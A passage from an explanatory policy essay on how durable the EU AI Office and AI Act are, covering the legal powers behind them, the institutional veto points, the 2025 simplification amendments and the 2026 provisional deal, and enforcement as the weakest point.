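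These powers legally belong to the Commission, not the Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, and leaves the Commission free to organise itself. A future Commission could therefore split up the Office or give its work to another department, but it would still have to ensure that the work was done.

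| What an opponent wants to change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| The British institute's remit, leaders or existence | The minister responsible or the prime minister |
| A British statute, if Parliament passes one | A majority in the Commons, after a delay of up to about a year in the Lords |
| The EU AI Office as an organisation | The Commission |
| The duties and powers in the AI Act | The Commission, the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments |

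Only the Commission can normally propose an amendment to the Act. The European Parliament then has to approve it, as do at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four governments can block a change if they represent more than 35 per cent of the population, as Germany, France, Austria and Ireland together do. A new majority in one country can't repeal the Act, and even a change of government in several large countries might not be enough.

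The Act also contains a partial defence against drift. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so must meet stricter duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold as technology develops, unless the Parliament or the governments object. But a Commission that wanted fewer models to face the stricter duties could also raise the threshold.

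### Did the 2025 amendments weaken the Office?

On November 19, 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act came into force, the Commission proposed to amend it as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules. The main change would delay the Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers, which were due to apply from August 2026. They would instead apply once technical standards and other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, the requirements would apply by August 2028 at the latest, instead of from August 2027.

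The proposal would also end companies' duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use. Governments and the Commission would instead encourage such training. More medium-sized companies would get the lighter treatment that the Act had reserved for small ones. Providers of generative systems already on the market would have until February 2027 to start marking the systems' output as artificial.

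The same proposal would expand the Office's role. The Act gave national authorities most of the responsibility for supervising AI systems, as distinct from the models underneath them. Under the proposal, the Commission would supervise a system through the Office when the same company had made both the system and its general-purpose model. It would also supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company such as OpenAI would answer to one supervisor for both its model and its chatbot, instead of a different authority in each country.

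In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal. It kept the delay to some of the Act's most important rules but replaced the flexible timetable with fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028. It also kept most of the expansion of the Office's powers, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance.

The Commission's incentives help explain that combination. It is the only institution that can propose amendments, and it employs the Office's staff. Like most organisations, it has an interest in simplifying the law in ways that bring work to its own staff. Member states had more reason to resist, because the change took responsibilities from their authorities, and the exceptions are consistent with that.

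The speed of the deal shows how little veto points protect a law when nobody who holds one wants to use it. Any of the three institutions could have kept the stricter original dates by refusing the deal, but all three were willing to postpone them. Many companies and governments were not ready for August 2026, and the standards were late. Veto points failed to protect the Civil Aeronautics Board for the same reason.

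A delay may also do lasting damage in Patashnik's terms. Spending on staff, software and audits would give companies a reason to defend the rule, and the delay postpones that spending by sixteen months. It also gives opponents time to ask for more. Companies that prepared early are the worst off and may be slower to prepare next time.

The duties on general-purpose models have held up better. They had applied since August 2025, before the Commission made its proposal, and the amendments left them largely unchanged. These duties are the closest to the work of the British and American institutes, since they require makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They also affect far fewer companies than the high-risk rules do, so fewer had a reason to lobby against them.

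Enforcement is the weakest point. Changing these duties requires three institutions to agree, but the Commission alone can decide how many investigations to open and how large a fine to seek. A Commission that feared American retaliation, or wanted to help European companies, could leave the Act and the Office intact and bring hardly any cases.
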